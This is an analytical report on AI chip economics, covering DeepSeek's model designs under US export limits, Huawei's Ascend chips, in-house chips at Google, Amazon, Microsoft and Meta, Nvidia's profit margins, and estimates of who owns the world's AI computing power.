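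Sutton's lesson is also hard to define precisely. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that it has held so far but asks for what range of problems it holds. Nor is it clear which methods count as general. AlexNet's filters build in the human insight that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. Developers today also pay experts to write training data, so some of the knowledge that researchers once wrote into programs now enters models through that data.

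### DeepSeek-V3 and the restricted H800

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek designed the model around the H800. Links between the eight chips in a server carry 400 billion bytes per second, counting both directions, compared with 900 billion for the H100. In practice, a chip can send about 160 billion bytes per second to others in its server and 40 billion to other servers.

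Slow links are a serious problem for a mixture-of-experts model because tokens must travel to the chips that hold their experts. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that communication took about as long as computation, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. The engineers wrote a schedule that does both at once and also changed the model.

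In each layer of V3, every token uses 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. With the 256 experts spread evenly over eight servers, a token might have to go to all eight. DeepSeek allowed at most four. The system sends one copy of the token to each chosen server, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. The four-server limit halves the traffic between servers in the worst case. If experts were chosen at random, each token would need 5.3 servers on average, so the limit would typically cut this traffic by about a quarter. However, it also means a token can't always use the eight experts that suit it best.

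The export rules had less influence on two other well-known features of V3. One is compressed attention, which reduces the data that the chip stores for each token of context to 70,000 bytes, compared with 516,000 for Llama 3.1 405B. A text of 128,000 tokens then takes up 9 billion bytes instead of 66 billion, on a chip with 80 billion bytes of memory. Zhao and colleagues present compressed attention as a response to limited memory, which is also a problem on unrestricted chips, and DeepSeek had already used the technique in V2.

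The other is training with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's theoretical speed and halves the data sent to the experts. It took considerable work because the H800 adds up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with long sums. The engineers therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. They also gave each small group of numbers its own scale. In trial runs, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from training with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's next generation of chips handles these scales in hardware, where DeepSeek had used software.

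Faster links would also let the same model answer faster. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication limits V3 to about 67 tokens per second per user over the links between H800 servers, and to about 1,200 over those in a GB200 rack. These limits are theoretical, but they show how much a model that sends its tokens to different experts depends on the interconnect.

### What the $5.6 million covers

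The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This covers the main training run, the extension to longer texts and post-training, but not earlier research and test runs. Buying the 2,048 H800 chips used for training would alone have cost about $61 million, if each cost about $30,000, like an H100.

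Some observers doubted the reported hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported figure. This makes the reported hours plausible for a model of this size, but it doesn't measure how good the model is.

Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, a factor of 9.8. Each model saw about 15 trillion tokens, so V3's fewer operations per token account for nearly all of the difference in hours. These figures imply that each H800 averaged about 370 trillion operations per second and each of Meta's H100s about 330 trillion.

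Hardware mattered despite the similar speeds, because V3 kept up only with the help of 8-bit arithmetic and a great deal of work on communication. V3's utilisation is 37% measured against the chip's 16-bit peak and 19% against its 8-bit peak. The tenfold saving in operations came from the mixture-of-experts algorithm, but the algorithm needed the system design to be worth using. Without the routing limit and the overlapping schedule, it would have been much slower on these chips.

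### DeepSeek-V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's next generation of models partly shows which design choices were concessions to the H800. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a larger model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token. Its main training run took about three times as many operations as V3's, by the usual formula.

| Choice in V3 | Main constraint | What V4 does |
|---|---|---|
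| At most four servers per token | Links between servers | Removes the limit |
| Compressed attention | Memory | Compresses further, to 10% of V3.2's stored context for texts of a million tokens |
| 8-bit training | Speed, memory and links | Goes down to 4 bits for most expert weights |

V4 abandons only the choice most closely tied to slow links, which suggests that this choice was a workaround and that the other two were general improvements. But DeepSeek may have dropped the limit because of better software, better chips or both. The V4 report calculates that each billion bytes per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. By that rule, the 50 billion bytes per second between H800 servers would support about 307 trillion operations per second, far below the chip's 8-bit peak of about 2,000 trillion. The 900 billion in a GB200 rack would support about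 5,500 trillion, slightly more than the GB200's 8-bit peak.

DeepSeek may well have had such chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from November 2026, recovered traces of the random numbers that a model's training starts from. The traces in recent models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers match Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which US rules restrict, while those in older models match the previous generation. For V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, physical Blackwell chips reproduced the pattern. This is good evidence of which chips created the starting weights, but it doesn't prove that the same chips trained the models. Until that is settled, V4 is weak evidence of what a developer can do without the newest hardware.

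Huawei's Ascend chips have so far been more important for running DeepSeek's models than for training them. Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (June 2026) that Chinese chip makers were succeeding at running models but struggling with training them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a research institute in Shenzhen, shows some of the reasons. The team post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips and at first reached only 11.67% utilisation with an open-source setup. They raised it to 34.22% by reorganising how the chips shared the work and rewriting kernels, a 2.9-fold gain without new hardware.

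V4's sparse attention was a poor fit for the Ascend chips. Skipping most of the earlier tokens saves operations, but the chip has to fetch the remaining ones from scattered places in memory. The chip's matrix units were more than 90% busy during ordinary matrix multiplication but mostly idle during this step, which took about a quarter of the computing time. The method reduces the operation count on any chip, but the time it saves depends on how well the chip handles irregular memory access, which is Hooker's argument applied to a single component.

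DeepSeek has since worked to improve the fit between its software and Huawei's Ascend chips. At the end of September 2026, it released Ascend versions of its main software libraries. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. In December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

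Training would be a harder test of Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek plans to train V5 on them, according to a Chinese press report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Levi Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the newer Ascend 950 as the main chip. If V5 is trained on Ascend chips and performs well, it will show that leading Chinese developers can train without Nvidia, but not how much extra that costs.

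### Similar scores on different chips

Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs for Claude, and OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia's GPUs. Their models nevertheless perform at similar levels. When DeepSeek released V4, it reported that V4-Pro scored just below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests, and estimated that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months. In DeepSeek's own agent tests, V4-Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5. All of these models now have successors, and the results deserve some caution because DeepSeek was comparing its own model with its rivals'. Even so, a large difference between TPU- and GPU-trained models would have been obvious.

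Models built on different chips get similar scores, which shows that a developer doesn't need Nvidia's chips to reach the frontier. Anthropic is an especially useful case because one company's researchers work with three families of chips. Engineers can evidently adapt a modern language model to any of them, although outsiders can't see how much work this takes or how each model's training was divided among the chips.

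The scores are much weaker evidence of which chip is better, because a company with worse chips can make up for them by buying more or by using better methods. Even a large hardware advantage would produce only a short lead, which is easy to miss when companies release models at different times. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the growth account with threefold algorithmic progress, it doubles about every three months. A developer whose chips did twice as much useful work per dollar would therefore be about three months ahead of an otherwise identical rival. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's gap of three to six months corresponds to roughly two to four times less effective compute.

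Any of these chips will do if a company has enough of them, but they all have large matrix units, high-bandwidth memory and fast links to many neighbours. Comparing the leading models therefore means comparing variations on one successful design. It doesn't show that quantity matters more than design, or how a Transformer would fare on a fundamentally different chip. A moderately better design would first reduce what a company pays for its computing, and only later, if at all, improve its models' scores.

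### The missing failures

Each of these histories shows that something was possible, such as training a near-frontier model on 2,048 restricted chips, and some also show how it happened. They are a poor basis for estimating how much hardware and algorithms contribute on average, because people write histories of successes and nobody has a list of the failures to compare them with. Even if nine out of ten successful ideas suited GPUs, the good fit would have made no difference if nine out of ten failed ideas suited GPUs too.

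A few algorithms that were rejected because of hardware are documented. DeepSeek developed an 8-bit number format, LogFMT, that gave better training accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats. Its engineers still rejected LogFMT because converting numbers to and from the format on the H800 could add 50–100% to the time spent on communication. Without their account, LogFMT would look like an algorithm that wasn't good enough. They suggested that future chips include circuits for this conversion.

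Ideas can also fail at first and succeed later, when the hardware or the models change. Researchers first tested multi-query attention in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its benefits were easy to miss. Josephson notes that it became an important optimisation as models grew and memory ran short, and developers used it in large models such as Google's PaLM. The algorithm did not change in that time, but anyone judging its contribution in 2019 would have given it almost no credit.

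## Cost estimates for cloud providers that design their own chips

Cloud providers design their own chips mainly to make computing cheaper. They don't need their own design to get good models, since developers have trained leading models on several kinds of chip. *TPUv7*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), traces the idea of AI-specific hardware at Google back to 2006. The idea became urgent when Google faced the prospect of paying to double its data centres, and it began the TPU in 2013 to avoid doing so, as Jouppi and colleagues recount.

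Much of the cost a provider can now avoid by designing its own chips is Nvidia's profit. Providers also design chips to suit work they know they will run, to secure supply, to bargain with Nvidia, and to offer cloud customers something rival clouds don't have.

### Avoiding Nvidia's profit margin

A company's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so its customers paid about four times what the products cost to make.

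A provider that designs its own chip still pays other companies' margins. Google sets the overall design of the TPU, while Broadcom handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom earns a gross margin of about 60% on TPUs, with a plausible range of 50–65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would cost Google $2,500 from Broadcom and about $3,970 at Nvidia's margin. Buying from Broadcom would save 37% if the two suppliers' chips cost the same to make.

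The published comparisons make the saving look larger. With an H100 at its 2025 price as 1, Epoch AI gives peak performance per dollar in late 2025 as 5.88 for Google's TPU v6e, 4.38 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.33 for Nvidia's GB300. But it uses procurement cost for the first two chips and Nvidia's sale price for the third. A simple correction removes the supplier's margin:

**Score at production cost = score at purchase price / (1 − gross margin)**

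At a 75% margin, the GB300's peak performance per dollar of manufacturing cost would be 2.33 / 0.25, or about 9.3, well above that of both in-house chips. At Nvidia's latest margin, it would be 9.2. If Google could buy GB300s for what they cost to make, it would get more peak performance per dollar from them than from its own TPUs.

The TPU price in that comparison still includes Broadcom's margin. The following calculation, which is not a published estimate, removes both margins. It also includes Ironwood, which is a closer match for the GB300 than the v6e is. Ironwood's score of 5.05 is based on its estimated price of $12,000 and its 8-bit speed, which is 2.33 times that of an H100.

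| Chip | Score at purchase price | Supplier's gross margin | Score at production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 74.8% (Nvidia) | 9.2 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 60% (Broadcom) | 14.7 |
| Google Ironwood | 5.05 | 60% (Broadcom) | 12.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | Unknown | – |

At purchase prices, Ironwood provides 2.2 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. At production cost, the advantage shrinks to 1.4 times. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in margins accounts for about 60% of Ironwood's advantage, and lower production cost per unit of performance accounts for the rest. For the v6e, the split is about even.

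These shares assume that Nvidia earns its company-wide margin on the GB300, but its margin there may be higher. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a margin of about 80% on the B200 chip alone. Nvidia mostly sells its Blackwell chips in larger assemblies, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's margin on those is probably lower. If the margin on the GB300 were 80%, it would score 11.7 at production cost, and margins would explain about 90% of Ironwood's advantage.

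The choice of number format has the opposite effect. The GB300's score appears to be based on its 4-bit speed, which is three times its 8-bit speed. For a buyer who uses 8-bit numbers, it would score about 1.5 at Nvidia's price and 6.1 at production cost, and margins would explain about 40% of Ironwood's advantage. Margins therefore explain more of the gap than design does for buyers who use 4-bit arithmetic, but not clearly for those who don't.

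The case that the saving comes from margins is stronger for Trainium2. Its suppliers would have to earn a 53% margin for the chip to match the GB300's 9.2 at production cost. Amazon does much of the design work itself through Annapurna Labs, a chip company it bought, and Epoch AI reports that Amazon's partners Marvell and Alchip earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. Trainium2 is therefore probably a less efficient design than the GB300 by this measure, but still much cheaper for Amazon. The evidence is thin, though, because the $4,000 price used to calculate Trainium2's score comes from a single SemiAnalysis estimate.

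Gross margins leave out research and development. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, came to $9.2 billion in the latest quarter, or 8% of revenue. The price Google pays Broadcom also excludes the salaries of Google's own chip and software engineers. The corrected scores therefore compare the cost of making one more chip, but a provider still has to recover the design cost.

### What a complete machine costs

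An Ironwood chip costs Google about 68% less than a GB200 costs Nvidia's customers, but both chips also need servers, networks, electricity and a building. Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's total cost of ownership is about 44% lower per Ironwood than for a GB200 server. Ironwood's peak speed and memory bandwidth are each about 10% lower than the GB200's, so its cost per peak operation is about 38% lower (0.56 / 0.90 = 0.62).

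Customers who rent Ironwood also pay Google's profit margin. Patel and colleagues estimate that their hourly cost is up to 30% lower than for the GB200 and about 41% lower than for the GB300. They think these figures reflect the price for Anthropic, which they estimate at $1.60 per chip per hour.

Their account of Anthropic's order for a million Ironwoods allows a rough check. Broadcom was to sell Anthropic 400,000 of the chips in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a GB200 rack at $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, so the Ironwood racks are 43–49% cheaper per chip. Anthropic was to rent the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip, enough for five years of continuous use at $1.60 an hour.

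The figures are consistent with each other but not independent, because they all come from SemiAnalysis, which sells its cost models to subscribers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) attributes the 44% saving to Google, but that figure also comes from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't confirmation from Google.

The largest savings also depend on how well a customer uses the chips. Patel and colleagues expect Anthropic to reach 40% utilisation on Ironwood, compared with 30% for a typical GB300 user, which would make each useful operation 52% cheaper on Ironwood. If both reached 30%, the saving would be 37%.

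There are two good reasons to expect higher utilisation on Ironwood. First, Nvidia calculates peak speed from the highest clock rate a chip can reach, even briefly. In tests designed to maximise speed, the H100's generation reached only about 80% of its stated peak, and Blackwell chips reached between 70% and 80%. Google had less reason to inflate its figures because it built TPUs mainly for itself. Second, Anthropic employs former Google engineers who know the chips well. The 40% figure is still a forecast, and a customer without such engineers might do worse on TPUs than on Nvidia's chips.

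Nvidia disputes that its rivals are catching up. Its shares fell more than 2.5% in November 2025 after a report that Meta might move some of its work to TPUs. In what *Nvidia* (Nusca, 2025) describes as an unusual public reply, the company claimed to be "a generation ahead of the industry" and to have the only platform that runs every AI model. In a statement to Wccftech, Nvidia added that its chips are more versatile than custom ones, which companies design for particular AI frameworks or functions.

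Versatile hardware is valuable to a buyer who doesn't know what models it will run in three years, but it may still cost more than a custom chip. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, challenged the claimed cost advantage of custom chips in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. MBI Deep Dives' *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser* quotes him inviting Amazon to demonstrate the 40% advantage it claims for Trainium, and making the same challenge about the TPU's cost advantage.

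Five months later, SemiAnalysis's public test of Ironwood met part of the challenge by confirming the chip's speed, but most of the chip's advantage per dollar depended on an assumed hourly cost.

### Designing for known workloads

A company that sells chips has to suit many buyers, but a cloud provider designing its own can leave out whatever its programs don't need. Until 2023 Google used TPUs mainly for the recommendation systems behind search and advertising. These do little arithmetic for each byte they read, so Google built chips with lower peak speeds than Nvidia's. It also gave up some speed for reliability, because a broken chip still costs money when it does no work.

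Google changed the balance between arithmetic and memory for language models in the v6e. It quadrupled the size of each systolic array and reached twice the peak speed of the previous large TPU, using the same manufacturing process and a similar silicon area. But it gave the v6e only two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with five on the H100. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the B200, memory accounts for $2,900 of the $6,400 production cost, while the logic that does the arithmetic accounts for less than 15%.

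Giving a chip less memory makes it look better in operations per dollar, which probably explains part of the v6e's score of 5.88. The v6e is also a good bargain for engineers who can split a model across many chips. Patel and colleagues call it unbeatable on cost for them but painful for novices. The newer Ironwood has much more memory and a lower score.

The corrected scores can't isolate the value of designing a chip for known workloads, because they leave out any gain in utilisation and include every other difference in production cost. A better test would run one provider's actual programs on both chips, but neither Google nor Amazon has to let outsiders do that.

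### Securing supply

A provider that designs its own chips doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to allocate it scarce GPUs, but it still depends on TSMC. Tom's Hardware describes CoWoS, the process by which TSMC joins chips to their memory, as a tighter constraint than manufacturing the chips themselves. It reports that Nvidia has secured about 60% of CoWoS capacity, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%.

A provider that designs its own chips gains a second way to get chips from TSMC, through Broadcom or another partner. This helps if the partner has reserved capacity that Nvidia would otherwise have used for a different customer. But Nvidia can outspend anyone competing for supplies. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

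A provider that designs its own chips still needs somewhere to install them. Patel and colleagues name electricity as Google's main bottleneck in late 2025, and blame slow contracting. Google could take up to three years after first talks with a data-centre company to sign an agreement. To get around this, Google promised to cover the rent of a smaller cloud company, Fluidstack, if Fluidstack couldn't pay. A chip programme therefore only partly secures a provider's supply of computing capacity, and the published figures aren't enough to estimate the dollar value of that security.

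### Bargaining with Nvidia

A customer with a credible alternative can ask Nvidia for better terms. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on all its Nvidia hardware before it had deployed any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch. They argue that Nvidia prefers to invest in such customers rather than cut prices, because lower prices would reduce its gross margin and alarm investors.

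Such an investment is a discount only if Nvidia offers more generous terms than other investors would. If its shares in OpenAI are worth what it paid, OpenAI has sold part of itself and saved nothing on chips. Nvidia might also have wanted to invest in a fast-growing customer even if TPUs didn't exist. The 30% is therefore better read as the size of the deal relative to OpenAI's hardware costs than as a measured fall in price.

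Nvidia's accounts show little sign of a general price cut. Its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026. The company expects the margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Competition could explain that fall, but so could the cost of introducing a new generation of chips. Investments in customers wouldn't appear in the gross margin.

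The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products from Nvidia in the latest quarter, so a 1% discount would save them about $600 million a quarter. If a provider spent $20 billion a year with Nvidia, a 5% discount would cover the cost of a $1 billion chip programme in one year, even if the provider never installed the chip.

But the threat has to be believable, which usually requires a working chip. Meta negotiated for billions of dollars' worth of TPUs in February 2026 and expanded its partnership with Nvidia in the same month. Christopher Cytera, writing for the policy institute CEPA, sees this as the normal pattern, in which cloud companies use their own chips to control costs and gain leverage but continue to buy Nvidia's.

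### Offering a distinct cloud product

A cloud provider that rents out Nvidia's chips offers much the same product as its competitors, which limits what it can charge. An in-house chip can be both cheaper for the customer and more profitable for the provider, because the two split the margin Nvidia would have earned.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Google earns a higher operating margin from renting Ironwoods to Anthropic than other providers earn from large GPU contracts, with only Oracle's contract with OpenAI coming close. At $1.60 an hour, an Ironwood brings in about $14,000 a year. If Google's hardware cost were close to the $25,000 per chip that Broadcom charges Anthropic for finished racks, rent would cover the hardware in about 1.8 years, not counting electricity, buildings and staff.

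List prices are a poor guide to returns. Google lists the v6e at $2.70 an hour, but according to Patel and colleagues, no major customer pays anywhere near that rate. If customers did, returns would be even better, with about two months of continuous rental covering the roughly $4,100 Google pays for the chip.

Amazon reports that its custom chips bring in revenue at a rate of more than $20 billion a year. That figure is revenue rather than profit, and it includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, so it doesn't show how much Trainium earns. Still, Anthropic uses more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, so at least one leading developer depends on Amazon's design.

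TPUs may become less distinctive as they succeed. Customers once had to use Google's cloud to get them, but can now also install them in their own data centres. Google therefore competes with Nvidia as a chip supplier as well as a cloud provider.

### How many chips pay for a design

Designing a chip and writing its software costs roughly the same whether the provider makes a thousand chips or a million. The break-even volume is the number at which the savings cover that fixed cost:

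**Break-even volume = fixed cost of design and software / saving per chip**

Companies rarely publish the fixed cost. Hooker's 2020 figure of $30–80 million per chip is probably far too low for a current data-centre chip and its software. The calculation below uses illustrative figures of $1 billion and $5 billion. The larger is more than half of what Nvidia spends on all its operations in a quarter.

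Google saves an estimated $27,700 on each Ironwood chip it uses instead of Nvidia hardware, based on Epoch AI's prices. A GB300 costs about $43,000 and has 2.53 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, while an Ironwood has 2.33 times the speed of an H100. An Ironwood is therefore 92% as fast as a GB300, so it replaces about $39,700 worth of Nvidia hardware and costs Google $12,000.

| Case | Nvidia hardware one Ironwood replaces | Saving per Ironwood | Break-even at $1 billion | Break-even at $5 billion |
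|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal utilisation, current price | $39,700 | $27,700 | 36,000 chips | 181,000 chips |
| Nvidia cuts its price by 30% | $27,800 | $15,800 | 63,000 chips | 317,000 chips |
| Ironwood reaches half the utilisation | $19,800 | $7,800 | 128,000 chips | 638,000 chips |
| Both | $13,900 | $1,900 | 530,000 chips | 2.6 million chips |

Anthropic alone ordered a million Ironwoods, so Google would easily recover the fixed cost in every case except the last one at $5 billion. A company that needs 50,000 chips would recover $1 billion only in the first case. This helps explain why the largest buyers have gone furthest with their own chips, while smaller clouds rent out Nvidia's.

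The same method gives a similar result for Amazon. Each Trainium2 replaces about $11,500 worth of GB300 and saves about $7,500, so a $1 billion programme breaks even at 134,000 chips and a $5 billion programme at 669,000. Amazon had installed 1.4 million by early 2026. The GB300 is newer than Trainium2, and the saving would be larger if Trainium2 were compared with the H100, which Nvidia was selling when Trainium2 came out.

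The results depend most on utilisation and Nvidia's price. On chip prices alone, an Ironwood would save nothing at any volume if it did less than 30% as much useful work per peak operation as a GB300. With power, buildings and other costs included, Patel and colleagues put the threshold at half the GB300's utilisation for Google and about 63% of it for Anthropic, which also pays Google's margin.

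If Nvidia sold the GB300 at its production cost of about $10,800, the same computing power would cost less from Nvidia than from Broadcom. A cloud provider that designs its own chips is therefore betting partly that Nvidia will keep its margin high. Any discount the provider wins from Nvidia by threatening to switch reduces how much it saves by using its own chips.

Broadcom makes a gross profit of about $7,200 on each $12,000 Ironwood chip, or $7.2 billion on a million chips. Google could hire a large engineering team for that much, but it would also have to take over work that Broadcom has done for seven generations of TPUs.

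### Delays and failed designs

The break-even calculation assumes that the chip arrives on time, works and suits the workload. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft reportedly designed its first accelerator, Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and never used it at scale in its AI services. At that volume, the saving per chip does little to recover the design cost.

Its successor, Maia 200, arrived about six months late. OpenAI had requested design changes that made the chip unstable in simulations, and members of the chip team left. Microsoft began deploying it in January 2026 and uses it to run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and its own Copilot assistant. The company claims 30% better performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had.

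Performance per dollar across the market has grown about 49% a year, and at that rate a 30% advantage disappears in eight months. A six-month delay in the chip's release would use up most of it. The market has improved in jumps, however, so a late chip may lose almost none of that advantage or may arrive just after a new Nvidia generation. Microsoft continues to buy chips from Nvidia and AMD.

Meta has built up its programme more gradually. Its first two chips, MTIA 100 and 200, were for running models rather than training them, and it has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips to serve Facebook and Instagram. Large, predictable workloads like this favour an in-house chip. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, according to Epoch AI, far less than the $7–7.5 billion that Google spent on TPUs.

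In March 2026 Meta announced four more generations, MTIA 300 to 500, with a new chip about every six months until 2027. From the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, computing speed grows 25-fold and memory bandwidth 4.5-fold. The last chip can therefore do more than five times as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as the first, a large change within two years for hardware meant to fit known workloads. Frequent releases make a chip less likely to be out of date when it arrives, but they also spread each design's fixed cost over fewer chips unless the generations share much of their engineering.

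Meta still trains its most advanced models on Nvidia's chips and doesn't present MTIA as a replacement for them. In February 2026 it agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips, reportedly for tens of billions of dollars. It therefore pays for its own chip programme as well as Nvidia's margin on much of its hardware.

Poor software support can leave a good chip underused. Some of Meta's research teams used TPUs from 2020 to 2023, but the chips worked poorly with PyTorch, and few other teams adopted them. Meta cancelled its TPU contracts. Google has since started building proper PyTorch support, partly to win Meta back as a customer.

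New model designs create more software work. TPUs are slow at sorting, which the usual programs for mixture-of-experts models use to send tokens to the right experts. Google's engineers wrote a kernel that avoids the sorting and reported that it ran three to four times as fast as their previous one. Before that, anyone who ran such a model with the public software got much less than the TPU's peak speed.

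Amazon has avoided some of these risks by designing for one very large customer. Epoch AI's rough guess is that Anthropic uses 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. A customer of that size makes it worthwhile to write software for the chip, and Amazon can decide what to build based on that customer's needs. Amazon would have a serious problem if Anthropic moved its work elsewhere, and moving is easier for Anthropic because it already uses TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. A later agreement to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity reduces Amazon's dependence on Anthropic. Amazon also plans for its next chip, Trainium4, to work alongside Nvidia's GPUs over Nvidia's links.

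Tesla gave up on Dojo, a training chip it had designed for its own use, in August 2025 after years of development. About 20 of its engineers left to start a new company, and Tesla went back to relying on Nvidia's hardware for training.

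## Who controls AI computing power, from sales and contract records

Some in-house chips have failed, but Google's and Amazon's now provide a large part of the world's AI computing power. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips still provided about two thirds of the total, and five American companies owned more than 70% of it. Both shares are estimates, because chip makers report their revenue but seldom publish how many chips they sold.

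### Estimating sales from company accounts

The most detailed public estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database. For Nvidia, Epoch AI calculates the number of chips of each model from the company's revenue:

**Chips sold = computing revenue × the model's share of that revenue / average price**

Nvidia publishes its computing revenue every quarter. Epoch AI infers each chip model's share of that revenue mostly from the company's remarks to investors, and chip prices from press reports and analysts.

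In late 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for the older generation and 15% too low for the newer one. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. With that weighting, the errors partly cancel, and the model's estimate of total computing power for the two generations is about 7% too low.

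Prices are a large source of error. Huang put revenue from the H100's generation at $100 billion, which implies $25,000 per chip if 4 million were sold. Epoch AI estimates revenue of about $126 billion, which would mean either a price of about $30,000 or sales of 5 million chips. Rounding and revenue from complete servers could each explain part of the gap.

Google doesn't publish its TPU spending or chip counts, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom accelerators and the rest from networking chips. Google accounted for roughly 90% of the accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion.

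Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* (2026) reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for a more recent quarter, Broadcom's third of fiscal 2026. Applying the same proportions, 65% and then 90%, and dividing by $12,000 per Ironwood chip gives about 810,000 TPUs. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates roughly 800,000. The agreement shows how few assumptions the count depends on, but it isn't independent confirmation, since Epoch AI's method uses the same kind of evidence.

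The mix of chip models is one of those assumptions. If Google had spent the same money on the older v6e at $4,100 each, it would have received almost three times as many chips but only about 16% more total computing power, because the two chips offer similar performance per dollar. Estimates of computing power are therefore more reliable than counts of chips.

Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for Amazon. Its January 2026 estimate of 2.5 million installed Trainium2 chips relied largely on satellite images of two data centres and guesses about their share of the total. A month later, Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million. The 1.1 million chips that Epoch overcounted would have had as much computing power as about 730,000 H100s, less than 4% of the global total for AI.

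Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. For most of its estimates, the upper end of the 90% interval is about twice the lower end. The conversion ignores memory and the links between chips, so it greatly understates the GB300's advantage in running AI agents. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, so the shares below are less reliable for judging who can serve the most users.

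### Shares by designer

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Amazon and Huawei rows below are calculated from Epoch AI's chip counts and that rounded total.

| Designer | Computing power, H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More than 13 million | Over 66% |
| Google (TPU) | Almost 4 million | Just under 20% |
| Amazon (Trainium2) | 0.9 million | About 5% |
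| Huawei (2024–25) | 0.7 million | About 4% |
| AMD and others | Remainder | Roughly 5% |

Nvidia has a smaller share of chips than of computing power, because many of the in-house chips are less powerful. Epoch AI attributes about half of the chips to Nvidia.

Google's share has probably grown since then. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, half the combined power of all TPUs in existence nine months earlier. Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending that trend from 2025 sales of just over 10 million H100-equivalents gives about 7 million sold in the third quarter of 2026. On this rough calculation, TPUs made up nearly 30% of the computing power sold that quarter. Most of the rest would still be Nvidia's.

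### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or around 5 million H100-equivalents. TPUs made up roughly three quarters of this. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, together owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

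Ownership is harder to estimate than sales because Nvidia sells many chips through server makers, so its direct customers are often not the final owners. Epoch AI combines Nvidia's statements with analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. Meta's share is higher than the 11% analysts gave it in 2024 because an unchanged share would have implied that chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom.

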